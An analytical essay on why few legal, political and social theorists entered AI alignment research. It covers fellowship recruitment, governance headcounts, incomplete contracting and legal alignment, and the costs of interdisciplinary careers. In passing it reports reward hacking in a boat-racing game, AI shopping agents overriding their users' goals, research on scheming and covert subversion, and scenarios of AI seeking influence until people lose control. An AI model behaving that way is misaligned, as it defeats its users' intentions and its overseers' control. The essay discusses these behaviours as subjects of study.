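A newcomer also needs someone to train her. Most of PIBBSS's first mentors were alignment researchers, who could explain AI to a political theorist but probably could not judge her political theory. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor describes "Connectors", researchers who link exploratory theory to experiment and sometimes start a new line of research. A scholar bringing an idea from jurisprudence into alignment would have to do something similar. The donor thinks training a Connector ideally takes 12 to 24 months. MATS, the larger programme the donor helped run, lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. There was also little demand for Connectors on the job market, and those who succeeded usually had organisations or teams built around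 them.

Mentors are scarce even for people with conventional training. By 2026 many technical fellowships were accepting fewer than 3 percent of applicants, yet more than 2,000 fellows were likely to finish such programmes that year. Employers could not find enough senior researchers to supervise them, so they favoured recruits who needed little supervision. A legal theorist who has just finished her doctorate can rarely work that independently in a field she has just entered.

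A professor such as Gabriel Weil, the tort scholar who joined PIBBSS in 2023, needs a supervisor less because he already has a method and a subject. It might make sense to recruit a few senior theorists first and have them supervise the junior ones who follow. Few job listings would help with this, since 80,000 Hours found that most were for people with one to nine years' experience, though employers told it they wanted more experienced people than their advertisements suggested.

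The shortage of jobs and mentors cannot fully explain why few theorists applied to PIBBSS, which invited them to apply for paid places. The lack of prospects after a summer fellowship might have deterred a cautious theorist, but a neuroscientist would have faced much the same problem. Gates was as pessimistic about neuroscientists without computational training as about social scientists, yet neuroscientists applied to PIBBSS anyway. The difference between the disciplines must therefore come from something that affected theorists more. Theorists may have been less likely to hear about the field, or they may have had a better alternative.

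### Who heard the call

Stanford HAI (2024) observes that much AI safety research comes from AI companies and from nonprofits funded by effective altruists, increasingly in collaboration with universities. People who attend the same conferences and read the same forums easily pass on news of a fellowship. Irving and Askell presented even their call for social scientists at an effective altruism conference in London in 2018 and published it in *Distill*, an online journal about machine learning. Few sociologists would have had a reason to follow either. PIBBSS's referral bounty had the same limitation.

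Most recruiters were looking for the best mathematicians and programmers, according to *Thoughts On Expanding the AI Safety Community*, a post by a community builder who had spent a summer in the San Francisco Bay Area. The post recommends introductory talks in other university faculties, consulting work for outside experts and teaching materials that assume less technical knowledge. It also raises the objections that established academics might not be interested or might resist unfamiliar ideas, and that a larger community might disagree more and be harder to lead. To reduce these risks, it suggests screening people by experience, background and references. Such screening would favour people existing members already knew, and a recruiter who worried about disagreement would have good reason to avoid political theorists.

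A doctoral researcher in law who attended an effective altruism conference in London in 2022 had met many people with governance expertise at law conferences, but very few among effective altruists working on the long-term future. The researcher blamed a lack of outreach and some bad press. The researcher also thought technical grantmakers might not see the point of a legal project, such as comparing how different legal systems could change trade secret law to make AI companies more open, and so proposed separate funds for non-technical work. Someone replied that funders already had interest and experience in this area, and the researcher conceded that a shortage of people might be the main constraint.

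Theorists were therefore probably less exposed to AI safety research than philosophers or computer scientists were. This evidence doesn't show how much less, because nobody involved surveyed law faculties or sociology departments to find out who had heard of it.

### The pull of governance

A lawyer or economist who worries about AI can go into governance, where her training is useful, but a neuroscientist has no equivalent option. Advisers have reinforced this difference. Gates pointed social scientists towards governance and policy, and *Thoughts On Expanding the AI Safety Community* suggests that political scientists work on regulation and on building support for it. It suggests that economists might contribute to alignment through mechanism design, but also proposes that they study liability, jobs and inequality.

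The jobs are mostly in policy too. On the 80,000 Hours board, listings that asked for policy skills outnumbered those that asked for legal skills by about twenty to one. 80,000 Hours reports that demand for policy skills rose after mid-2023, around the time it moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. Employers may have wanted more policy staff, or 80,000 Hours may have looked harder for policy jobs. These explanations can't be separated using its figures.

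Governance work could draw theorists away from alignment even if they remain interested in AI. A scholar of contract law, for example, might write a briefing on next month's bill instead of studying how an AI agent should interpret an incomplete instruction. But governance may also attract people whom alignment would never have reached. Finding out which effect is larger would require asking lawyers and economists in governance what they would otherwise have done. If most would have stayed in private practice or worked on other subjects, governance has brought them into AI safety.

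### Does the gap shrink when governance counts?

The most detailed recent headcount suggests that governance has grown quickly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work, including governance, policy and advocacy. For 2022, the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. On these figures, the non-technical share of the field rose from 25 to 45 percent.

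The rise is probably exaggerated, because the later count includes more organisations. The analysis estimates that non-technical staff grew by about 30 percent a year and technical staff by 21 percent. Working backwards from 2025 at those rates gives about 230 non-technical and 340 technical staff in 2022, a non-technical share of 40 percent. Governance was already a large part of the field when PIBBSS ran its first fellowship, and some of the lawyers and economists the organisers missed may have been working in it.

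Adding up the organisations on the non-technical list shows what kinds of work it covers.

| Type of organisation | Full-time staff, 2025 | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 223 | European AI Office (50), Centre for the Governance of AI (40), UK AI Security Institute (25) |
| Research | 161 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25), Center for Security and Emerging Technology (20) |
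| Advocacy | 79 | Pause AI (20), The Future Society (18) |
| Forecasting | 20 | Epoch AI (20) |
| Whistleblower support and monitoring of AI companies | 6 | The AI Whistleblower Initiative (5) |

Only about a third of these 489 people work at organisations classed as doing research. Adding the Centre for the Governance of AI, which also does substantial research, brings the total to about 200. The list leaves out the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation that employs legal scholars, so it misses some of the people who matter most here. Its staff numbers are, by its own description, intuitive guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Readers disputed several of them, including low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But even a large correction would leave a small field. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) estimated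 that the people working on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Counting governance researchers therefore narrows the gap, at least for people trained in law, politics and economics. Whether it does so for theorists depends on what the 200 or so governance researchers studied, which the headcount does not record. If one in five were theorists of the kind PIBBSS wanted, there would be about 40 of them, compared with 600 people in technical safety. The only two organisations labelled interdisciplinary on the technical list, one of which is PIBBSS, have ten staff in total. Even on a generous guess, most theorists in AI safety are probably working on how governments and companies should control AI, and very few on how an AI system itself should act.

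## Whether their questions fit the problems of alignment

Theorists of law, politics and institutions may also be scarce in alignment because its questions, as researchers usually phrase them, leave these theorists little to do. This explanation assumes that researchers move most easily into fields whose questions and vocabulary resemble their own, and that social theory has little of either in common with alignment. A philosopher who has spent years on what it means to have a goal can start work on alignment almost at once, while an institutional economist may recognise nothing in a paper on the internal structure of neural networks. If both assumptions hold, more advertising and more places would achieve little until somebody restated the problems in terms social theorists could use.

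### What the fellows' projects showed

The evidence that shared vocabulary matters comes mainly from an appendix to the review of the 2022 fellowship, in which PIBBSS's organisers compared 18 research projects. Nine concerned the foundations of agency, the alignment of complex systems, or digital minds. Decision theorists, information theorists and cognitive scientists already ask such questions, so fellows and mentors could talk to each other fairly easily. The programme only had to steer fellows towards the questions that mattered most for AI. The organisers judged that about half of these nine projects gained momentum.

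Progress was less predictable on the five projects that applied ideas from other sciences to machine-learning systems, and these projects excited the mentors less. A biologist who wants to use the theory of natural selection to explain something in a neural network must first decide what in the network corresponds to an organism or a trait, and there is no existing theory for deciding this. The organisers concluded that such projects needed new concepts much more than the others did. The projects that went well were mostly by fellows who already knew machine learning.

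The organisers acknowledged that work on the nature of agency, the subject of the easier projects, helps alignment mostly indirectly, by improving predictions of what AI systems will do or descriptions of what people want from them. The harder projects were closer to methods a developer could use.

These are the organisers' own judgements of a few projects, and half of nine is only four or five. Nobody measured the effect for social theorists. The cohort had few if any, and the appendix does not discuss the two economists' work separately. The comparison also concerns progress after admission. Physicists and brain scientists applied readily, even though some of the harder projects drew on their disciplines. Unfamiliar concepts seem to slow researchers down once they arrive, but the idea that they also keep researchers from applying is only an inference.

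Alignment also fits philosophy well partly because philosophers and computer scientists were the first to work on it and named its problems in terms their colleagues recognise. For example, alignment researchers call it "reward hacking" when a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Contract lawyers might have called this "performance in bad faith" if they had founded the field.

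### Rewards as contracts

In 2018, four years before the first PIBBSS fellowship, a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics made almost exactly that translation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield) compared the reward functions that guide AI systems with the contracts that guide people. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system's behaviour to raise the score. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

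Economists call the ideal agreement between a principal and an agent a complete contingent contract. It specifies what the agent will receive for every action in every circumstance. For most purposes nobody can write one, because it would be too expensive, people can't foresee everything, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or to let a judge fill it when more information is available.

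Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found that most of these reasons have counterparts in AI. Designers overlook circumstances, decide that further effort isn't worthwhile, or want something that no known technique can teach. They may also release a system with a rough reward and plan to improve it later. A flawed reward function is therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and the useful question is how to design a good one knowing that it will be wrong somewhere.

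Economists have results that bear on alignment. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job well, strong incentives for those parts can do harm. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better.

An invented example shows the same effect. A warehouse robot can work at three speeds. Each box it moves is worth $1 to the owner, and a sensor detects only a fifth of the damage the robot does. The reward for a shift is a fixed sum per box minus the damage detected.

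| Speed | Boxes moved | Actual damage | Value to the owner | Reward at $1 a box | Reward at $0.40 a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | $60 | $40 | $88 | $28 |
| Steady | 80 | $10 | $70 | $78 | $30 |
| Slow | 50 | $0 | $50 | $50 | $20 |

A designer who rewards each box at its true value of $1 gets a fast robot that produces $40 of value. Cutting the reward to 40 cents makes the steady speed score highest, and the owner gets $70. Any reward between about 7 and 50 cents would work. Multiplying the penalty for damage by 2.5 instead would have the same effect, since only the ratio of reward to penalty matters. The right reward for moving boxes depends on how well the sensor measures damage.

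If the sensor detected no damage, the fast speed would score highest at every positive rate. A teacher on a fixed salary has other reasons to teach well, such as pride or the opinion of her colleagues, but the robot has only the score.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then turned from economics to law, using a standard case in which a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room and then encounters a vase in its path. The reward function does not cover vases, so the robot knocks this one over. A human mover whose contract did not mention vases would walk around it. She knows that she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed, and that a court would read a duty of care into the agreement. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had told economists in the 1980s that contracts work only because they are embedded in social relations of this kind. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield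 conjectured that any robust solution to alignment would also have to draw on norms from outside the reward function.

They thought programming in one community's norms was as impossible as writing a complete contract. The boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the patients might regard the vase as sacred and believe that breaking it would anger the gods. An AI system would need some way of working out what the people concerned would treat as a breach.

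The comparison is limited because human agents bring their own interests to a negotiation, while designers choose an AI system's goals. Some explanations of why contracts are incomplete depend on bargaining. For example, one party may stay silent about a risk to avoid revealing what it knows. These explanations apply less well to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield replied that a conflict of interest arises as soon as the written reward differs from what the designer values, so economists' models of strategic behaviour still apply. They regarded their suggestions about more powerful systems, which might resist changes to their rewards, as speculative.

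Institutional economists could therefore have found their own questions in alignment research well before PIBBSS advertised for them. But shared questions help recruitment only if the people being recruited know about them, and few economists would have come across the paper, which appeared in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society.

### Where the economists' models stop

A dispute about agency rents showed that a field can have the right terms for a problem without having the right tools. An agency rent is what an agent earns beyond the pay needed to get the job done, because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the debate experiments, described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and some come to seek influence for its own sake, until people lose control. In *Agency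 Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) took this as a prediction that agency rents would grow until they ruined humanity.

Hanson objected that nothing in the large literature on agency supported such a prediction. Economists had found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and easy coordination between agents, but intelligence was not one of them. Most models already assume agents who reason perfectly, yet predict only modest losses. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, where it is not obvious that the child does worse with cleverer ones. He thought anyone who believed AI was radically different had the burden of showing why.

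Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put the objection to Christiano. He answered that he did not expect unusually high rents, but that even ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich and therefore a powerful competitor to people. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Principal-agent models can estimate how much an agent keeps, but not what she does with it later. For example, if an agent spends her earnings on a gun and shoots her employer, the employer's loss is not an agency rent.

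Carlier and Davidson then considered an older fear, that an AI system will pursue its goal by some disastrous means its designers never imagined. Nearly all principal-agent models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that anyone could easily write a model in which the principal unknowingly rewards a catastrophic action. Economists have paid such models little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, after what they described as an extensive search that included asking specialists in contract theory. One reader pointed out that they had not explained how they searched.

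Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce the contract, which may not hold for an agent more powerful than the courts. Another reader thought this mattered less than it seemed, because developers shape an AI system's motives through training and so don't need a judge to hold it to an agreement.

In the comments on the post, Hanson complained that the same criticism applies to any theory, since every model has assumptions and covers only some cases. He said supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow quite directly from its assumptions. Carlier and Davidson agreed that new models could be useful. They suggested that rents should be higher where AI systems do complex work that is hard to monitor, and lower where many similar systems compete for the same job. They knew of no economist who had studied this.

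The dispute partly supports the claim that the fit is poor. Economists and alignment researchers both talk about principals, agents and hidden information, but economists have usually assumed away the cases that worry alignment researchers most. An ambitious contract theorist might see this as an opportunity, though Garrett's remark suggests that her colleagues might find the obvious first model too simple to be interesting.

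The two fields have since moved somewhat closer. A later comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment in which AI agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did a simple online shopping task and overrode the objectives of the people they were shopping for. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) examines scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal of its own. Safety researchers call some varieties of it "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion", and the paper argues that economists who work on mechanism design had already defined these ideas. If so, the fields are separated partly by different names for the same ideas, and economists may not recognize concepts they already teach.

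### An ambiguous rule

Legal theorists had a more basic difficulty, because conventional software follows exact rules while lawyers reason with open standards such as reasonable care. Jack Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, considers this mismatch historically the greatest obstacle to connecting law with alignment, but thinks it is quickly disappearing as AI systems get better at reasoning about such standards. Companies now write many of the principles for their AI systems in ordinary language, and people or AI systems have to interpret them.

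Suppose a letting agency uses an AI system to screen applications for flats, and one of the system's rules reads: "Do not consider an applicant's race, religion, sex or other characteristics." Taken literally, "other characteristics" would include income and references, so the system could not screen anyone. If an applicant pays part of her rent with housing benefit, may the system count that against her?

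Kolt and colleagues describe three ways law could help, which together make up legal alignment. One is to use the content of the law. The system would do what the law requires of a human letting agent, whether or not that law applies to software. If landlords may not reject people for receiving benefits, the system would not reject them for that reason. But someone must decide which country's law to use, since the flat, the agency and the company that built the system may be in three different countries, and how certain the system has to be that it is complying.

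Another way is to borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation, which matter most when no law gives an answer. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as those listed. This reading lets the system consider income, but leaves open whether receiving housing benefit is the same kind of thing as religion or sex. A judge who stays close to the text might say no, because a benefit is a source of money and the listed items are traits of a person. A judge who looks to the rule's purpose might say yes, if that purpose is to stop landlords from shutting out groups they dislike. A third might look for earlier decisions about similar applicants.

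Legal theorists have argued for generations about which of these judges is right. Kolt and colleagues deliberately don't take sides, but the designer of the letting system has to pick one, at least implicitly. The dispute between Hart's followers and Dworkin's therefore has a practical application in alignment.

The remaining way is to copy legal structures. The letting system could follow agency law's duty to ask before acting and refer the doubtful application to a person. Trustees and company directors owe a duty of loyalty, which raises the question whether the system serves the landlord alone. Many officials must give reasons for their decisions, and a rejected applicant could ask for reasons too. Kolt and colleagues also mention shareholders' rights to information and control as a possible model for supervising AI systems.

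Researchers have begun to test some of these ideas. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two experiments based on American legal practice. In one, researchers prompted AI models to follow interpretive strategies adapted from those of judges. In the other, they repeatedly rewrote ambiguous rules to clarify them, much as a government agency revises its regulations. Both methods showed early promise in reducing the scope for conflicting interpretations.

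Legal alignment differs from AI regulation, which places duties on the people and companies that make or use AI systems. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, because obeying the law is necessary for good conduct but not sufficient. Law often lags behind technology, and some legal concepts, such as criminal intent, may not suit a machine. Most existing tests in this area measure how well AI systems perform legal tasks, and few measure whether the systems themselves obey the law.

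Boeglin, a legal scholar who also contributed to the survey by Kolt and colleagues, wrote his own version for lawyers. He imagines asking ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for a night in May 2027. The Indianapolis 500 is that day, and the best available room costs $1,000. An equally good hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis is much cheaper. The right choice depends on whether the user is going to the race, which the instruction does not mention.

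Boeglin divides the alignment problem into four parts, each with its own body of law. Control means keeping the system to its task, so one that books hotels should not book a room without authority. Orientation concerns whom the system serves, so it should not choose a hotel because the booking earns its developer a higher commission. Divination, as he calls it, means working out the user's wishes from the instruction, earlier bookings and commercial custom. Ethics sets limits whatever the user wants, so the system may not blackmail the hotelier for a discount. Lawyers have usually treated law as an umpire that penalises bad conduct by AI, but Boeglin thinks it could also be a coach that shows what good conduct looks like.

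He avoids most of the field's terms, including reward hacking, because he thinks technical language dates quickly, makes alignment look like an engineering problem when much of it is normative, and hides how much alignment overlaps with old legal concerns. This is close to direct testimony that vocabulary has kept lawyers away, though it is the opinion of one scholar who was not himself deterred.

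### When the institutions are the problem

In all these cases, theorists bring their knowledge to a problem that engineers had already defined. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), co-written by PIBBSS co-founder Nora Ammann, defines a problem that starts in the theorists' own fields. It applies the word "alignment" to whole societies, calling an economy, a culture or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. The paper warns that societies could slowly lose this alignment even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

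People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot run without them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 percent of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Companies need workers, and workers have money to spend, so the economy produces much of what ordinary people want. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, the link between what the economy produces and what people want would weaken. Any company that kept people in charge on principle would tend to lose to competitors that did not.

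The argument about the state will be familiar to political economists. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and have less reason to give them a say. They can also use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to behave similarly. Governments also depend on soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order, and automated forces might remove that check. Kulveit and colleagues cite Margaret Levi for the claim that even democratic states rely on voluntary compliance. Levi was one of the leaders of the Stanford workshop that OpenAI helped to organise in 2019.

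Obvious remedies may only move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Culture might not help either. In the past, beliefs that badly harmed their followers tended to die out with the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep such beliefs in circulation without any human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues base this argument on incentives and do not estimate how likely the outcome is or how much automation it would take. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it. They think aligning individual AI systems would not be enough, and expect the work to require economics, political science, sociology and institutional theory, among other fields. North asked what makes rulers keep their promises to people. A political economist could use the same vocabulary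 to study what happens when rulers no longer need those people.

### Which disciplines still lack a bridge

Wider definitions of alignment have made it much less convincing than it was in 2022 to say that lawyers' and economists' questions fit the field poorly. In 2022 an economist could have read about incomplete contracts and agency rents, if she knew where to look. A legal theorist had less to read, since most of the work that Kolt and colleagues draw together under legal alignment appeared later. But the new work comes from a small, overlapping group. Gillian Hadfield helped write both the 2018 paper on contracts and the 2026 survey of legal alignment, and Boeglin contributed to the survey and wrote his own article. A few people who know both sides can show that a connection exists without many others having noticed it.

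Political theorists' questions fit existing work on alignment only in part. Kolt and colleagues base much of their case for legal alignment on the law's legitimacy, which they trace to public and accountable procedures in democracies. Political theorists know the question of legitimacy well, but Kolt and colleagues largely treat it as answered. AI systems will also operate in countries whose people did not choose their laws, and in disputes between people who live under different laws. Legal alignment leaves open how a system should act in these cases, which is a problem of political theory.

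Analytical sociology has the least work connecting it to alignment. The closest is *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) by Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He praises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including society but argues that they use sociology only superficially. In his reading, they describe how one loss of influence leads to another, but not how people might notice and push back, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters did when they went on strike over AI. He expects AI to create a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on it and an opposing bloc of those it has displaced.

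Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is true. A rumour that a bank is failing, for example, can make it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect transformative AI, possibly before it exists. He doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, the European Union and China have such different institutions that AI will spread through them at different speeds.

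Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that people would resist. They argued that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that governments with advanced surveillance could stop protests before they grew. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people would organise while employers and governments still needed them.

Analytical sociologists have tools for such a question. Granovetter, whose work on contracts influenced Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, is also known for a simple model of how crowds form. Imagine 100 clerks whose employer plans to replace them with AI. The first is willing to strike alone, the second will strike once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first clerk walks out, the second follows, and soon all 100 are on strike. Now suppose the second clerk is slightly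 more cautious and needs two colleagues to go first. Then nobody joins the first clerk, even though the workforce is almost exactly as angry as before.

A forecast based on average discontent would miss this difference, as would a scenario in which the public either stays passive or rebels. Jedlička argues mainly from historical parallels, which he presents as aids to thought and not as predictions. A sociologist could go further and ask how automation changes each clerk's threshold, since a clerk whom software can replace the same afternoon has less reason to strike first. This would apply the last step of Coleman's boat, from individual actions to social outcomes, to a problem that alignment researchers already take seriously.

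If poor fit was the main obstacle in 2022, applications from legal theorists and political economists should have risen as these connections appeared, while those from analytical sociologists should have stayed low. PIBBSS's application records could show whether this happened. If all four groups stayed away equally, the cause would have to be something they share, such as how universities reward their work.

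## Careers, journals and the cost of changing field

Academics in every discipline depend on their colleagues for jobs, grants and promotion. If a political theorist's colleagues take no interest in AI safety, the months she spends on it will do little for her career and may harm it. This could explain why so few theorists applied to PIBBSS, but only if they stood to lose more than physicists and neuroscientists did.

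### Papers before posts

In PIBBSS's first summer, some fellows still answered to a university or an employer. According to PIBBSS, such ties could reduce the time fellows gave to the programme and influence what they studied and produced. The organisers also suspected that academic incentives had led fellows across the cohort to aim for papers when a forum post would have reached other safety researchers sooner. They thought the research had gone fairly well but that too little of it was public by the end of the summer.

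When a reader asked why the organisers had not linked to the projects they praised, the organisers replied that some teams had posted updates and others had sent manuscripts to academic venues. Several projects were unfinished, some fellows worried that their findings could be misused, and some work was meant only to inform a mentor's research. Academic incentives were therefore only one cause of the delay.

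Most of these fellows were natural scientists or philosophers. PIBBSS's experience is evidence that scientists also respond to academic rewards, and that these rewards did not stop them from applying. The organisers' plan to be more careful about accepting fellows with competing commitments might have made theorists scarcer, because it would exclude applicants such as a young political theorist with a book to finish.

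### What each discipline rewards

The rules for promotion are unusually well documented in economics. Heckman and Moktan (2018), in *Publishing and promotion in economics*, followed economists whom the top 35 American departments hired between 1996 and 2010. Those with three articles in the discipline's five leading journals received tenure, a permanent post, at 4.7 times the rate of economists who had published a similar amount elsewhere. Because the first group may simply have been better economists, Heckman and Moktan also asked junior faculty to imagine two candidates whose articles were equal in number and quality, only one of whom had published in the top five. On average, respondents in the top ten departments gave that candidate an 89 percent chance of getting tenure ahead of the other. The survey measures what junior economists believe, not actual tenure decisions, but their beliefs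 determine which projects they take on.

Heckman and Moktan also found that editors tend to choose papers by people they know, and that some editors serve for many years. They argue that this makes it harder for new ideas and outsiders to get into the journals, and that it rewards follow-up work, which referees find easier to judge. An economist who wanted to model an AI agent with options its principal had never imagined would have few earlier papers to build on.

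Students edit most American law reviews, and an author can submit the same article to many of them at once, so a legal scholar doesn't need to persuade a specialist referee that AI matters. She still has to persuade a hiring committee, and many aspiring professors spend a year or two in a temporary post at a law school writing the articles they will be judged on. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says that strong candidates tend to have good grades and some mix of legal practice or a judicial clerkship, law review work, publications, a research agenda and further degrees. An article on AI agents and the duty of loyalty could fit comfortably into such an application.

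In political theory, a book from a respected university press can take years to write but often counts for more than several articles. Sociologists give particular weight to two general journals, the *American Sociological Review* and the *American Journal of Sociology*, although some departments prefer books. To publish in either journal, an analytical sociologist who simulates how firms adopt AI agents has to interest referees who may study families or crime. These conventions vary by department and country.

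AI researchers publish their best work at conferences. Davies, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models*, argue that this makes joint work with social scientists a poor career move, because even the best of it rarely appears in a venue that both fields respect. They recommend following FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, which lets authors present a paper without formally publishing it, so that a sociologist can still send it to a journal in her own discipline.

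The length of a fellowship may also matter. In three months, a physicist working with a mentor might finish most of a short paper, while a political theorist might finish part of a chapter, and only if the project fit into the book she was writing. This is an inference from how the two disciplines publish, and PIBBSS did not report asking anyone about it.

### The price of crossing disciplines

Researchers have measured the disadvantages of interdisciplinary work in several ways, though not for AI safety in particular. Funding data are useful because funders keep records of the projects they reject. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals that the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme received between 2010 and 2014. The programme funds basic research in every discipline. Applicants choose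 from 1,238 research codes and state how much of their project falls under each code they choose.

Bromham and colleagues turned these percentages into a score from 0 to 1, using a formula that ecologists developed to measure biodiversity. A project split evenly between biology and art scores higher than one split evenly between biochemistry and genetics. In their model, the chance of funding falls from 20.5 percent for a project in a single field to 14.7 percent for one with the maximum score. They could not tell whether assessors were biased against wide-ranging proposals or those proposals were weaker on average.

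Interdisciplinary researchers also publish slightly less, but are cited more. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied 854 researchers at university centres that work with industry, and scored their roughly 32,000 articles by the range of disciplines in the references. A researcher more interdisciplinary than 80 percent of the sample published 24 articles and received 297 citations, compared with 26 articles and 253 citations for one more interdisciplinary than only 20 percent.

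The penalty came from combining distant fields in the same article. People who wrote separate articles in different disciplines published more. Interdisciplinary papers did not spend longer under review, so Leahey and colleagues attributed most of the delay to the work of learning another field and communicating with people trained in it. A legal theorist could therefore limit the penalty by writing one article for lawyers and another for AI researchers, though neither might then contain her whole argument.

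Scholars who retrain later in life describe similar difficulties. Leahey's *Outcomes and Impacts of Interdisciplinary Research* summarises interviews with 18 holders of a Mellon Foundation fellowship that gives established academics formal training in a second discipline. Although they already had tenure, they had trouble both producing interdisciplinary work and getting others to evaluate it.

The effect on pay is less certain. Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2022), in *The interdisciplinarity dilemma*, found that researchers at the University of Florida who drew on more disciplines tended to earn less but win more grants, though this correlation is preliminary. The grant finding is compatible with the Australian result, because researchers with a lower success rate can still win more grants by applying more often.

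Changing field can put people at a disadvantage even before their careers begin. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that doctoral programmes are less likely to admit applicants from another discipline. A reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. Those who get in are less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work. If the same holds for AI safety, an established safety researcher's recommendation would help a theorist greatly, but few of those researchers work in her subject.

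The evidence is mixed. *Navigating interdisciplinary coastal research in the UK* cites a study by Millar, who found that Australian doctoral graduates with interdisciplinary dissertations were more likely than others to get academic jobs and published more. The UK paper suggests that temporary posts on interdisciplinary projects may be plentiful, but that disciplinary boundaries become an obstacle when people look for permanent ones.

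### Do theorists lose more than scientists?

Physicists and neuroscientists also need publications and permanent jobs, so these penalties can explain the gap only if they are larger for theorists. The most direct comparison is in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which covers 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and went on to tenure-track jobs at American universities. It scores each person's doctoral research from 0 to 1 for interdisciplinarity and estimates how a higher score changed the odds of a job at a university in the top 5 percent for the subject.

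| Field | Change in the odds for each 0.1 rise in the score | Chance of a top job after a 0.3 rise, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | −10.5% | 3.6% |
| Physics and engineering | −11.2% | 3.6% |
| Biology and health | −12.4% | 3.4% |
| Life and earth sciences | −13.1% | 3.3% |

The last column applies the estimates to an imaginary candidate. Social scientists face about the same penalty for changing field as natural scientists, and possibly a slightly smaller one. The exception was mathematics and computing, where Zheng and colleagues found no clear penalty. That might help explain why mathematicians move into AI safety, but not why neuroscientists do.

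Other studies find a general penalty for interdisciplinary work. In Australia, interdisciplinary proposals did worse in nearly every field. Fontana and colleagues found that combining very different disciplines in one article reduced its citations, whatever the scholar's discipline.

Zheng and colleagues put economists, sociologists and other social scientists in one group, so their averages could hide worse outcomes for institutional economists or political theorists. Their sample also leaves out anyone who never found a tenure-track job, so the comparison would not show whether interdisciplinary theorists leave academia more often than interdisciplinary physicists.

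Some evidence suggests that theorists could face a larger penalty. *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move* (Times Higher Education, 2022), by Riccardo Fini and three colleagues, describes an analysis of 55,497 résumés from academics seeking the accreditation that lets them become professors at Italian public universities. Panels from 174 disciplines judged the candidates and penalised those who worked across disciplines, especially in small, close-knit disciplines that rely heavily on their own journals. Political theory and legal philosophy arguably fit that description better than physics does.

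Leahey and colleagues found that the loss of output associated with interdisciplinary work was smaller in fields where such work was already common, and seemed to vanish in the most interdisciplinary fields, such as the life sciences. A brain scientist who already works with statisticians and engineers may find it easier to move into alignment than a legal philosopher who mostly reads other legal philosophers.

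Philosophy doesn't fit this explanation well. It is also fairly small, depends on its own journals and has few permanent jobs, yet it supplied more of PIBBSS's first fellows than any other discipline. Philosophers may be able to publish work on agency or goals in ordinary philosophy journals, in which case they aren't really changing field. If so, recruitment depends on how well the questions fit the discipline, not on how harshly the discipline treats people who leave it.

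### What a fellowship pays

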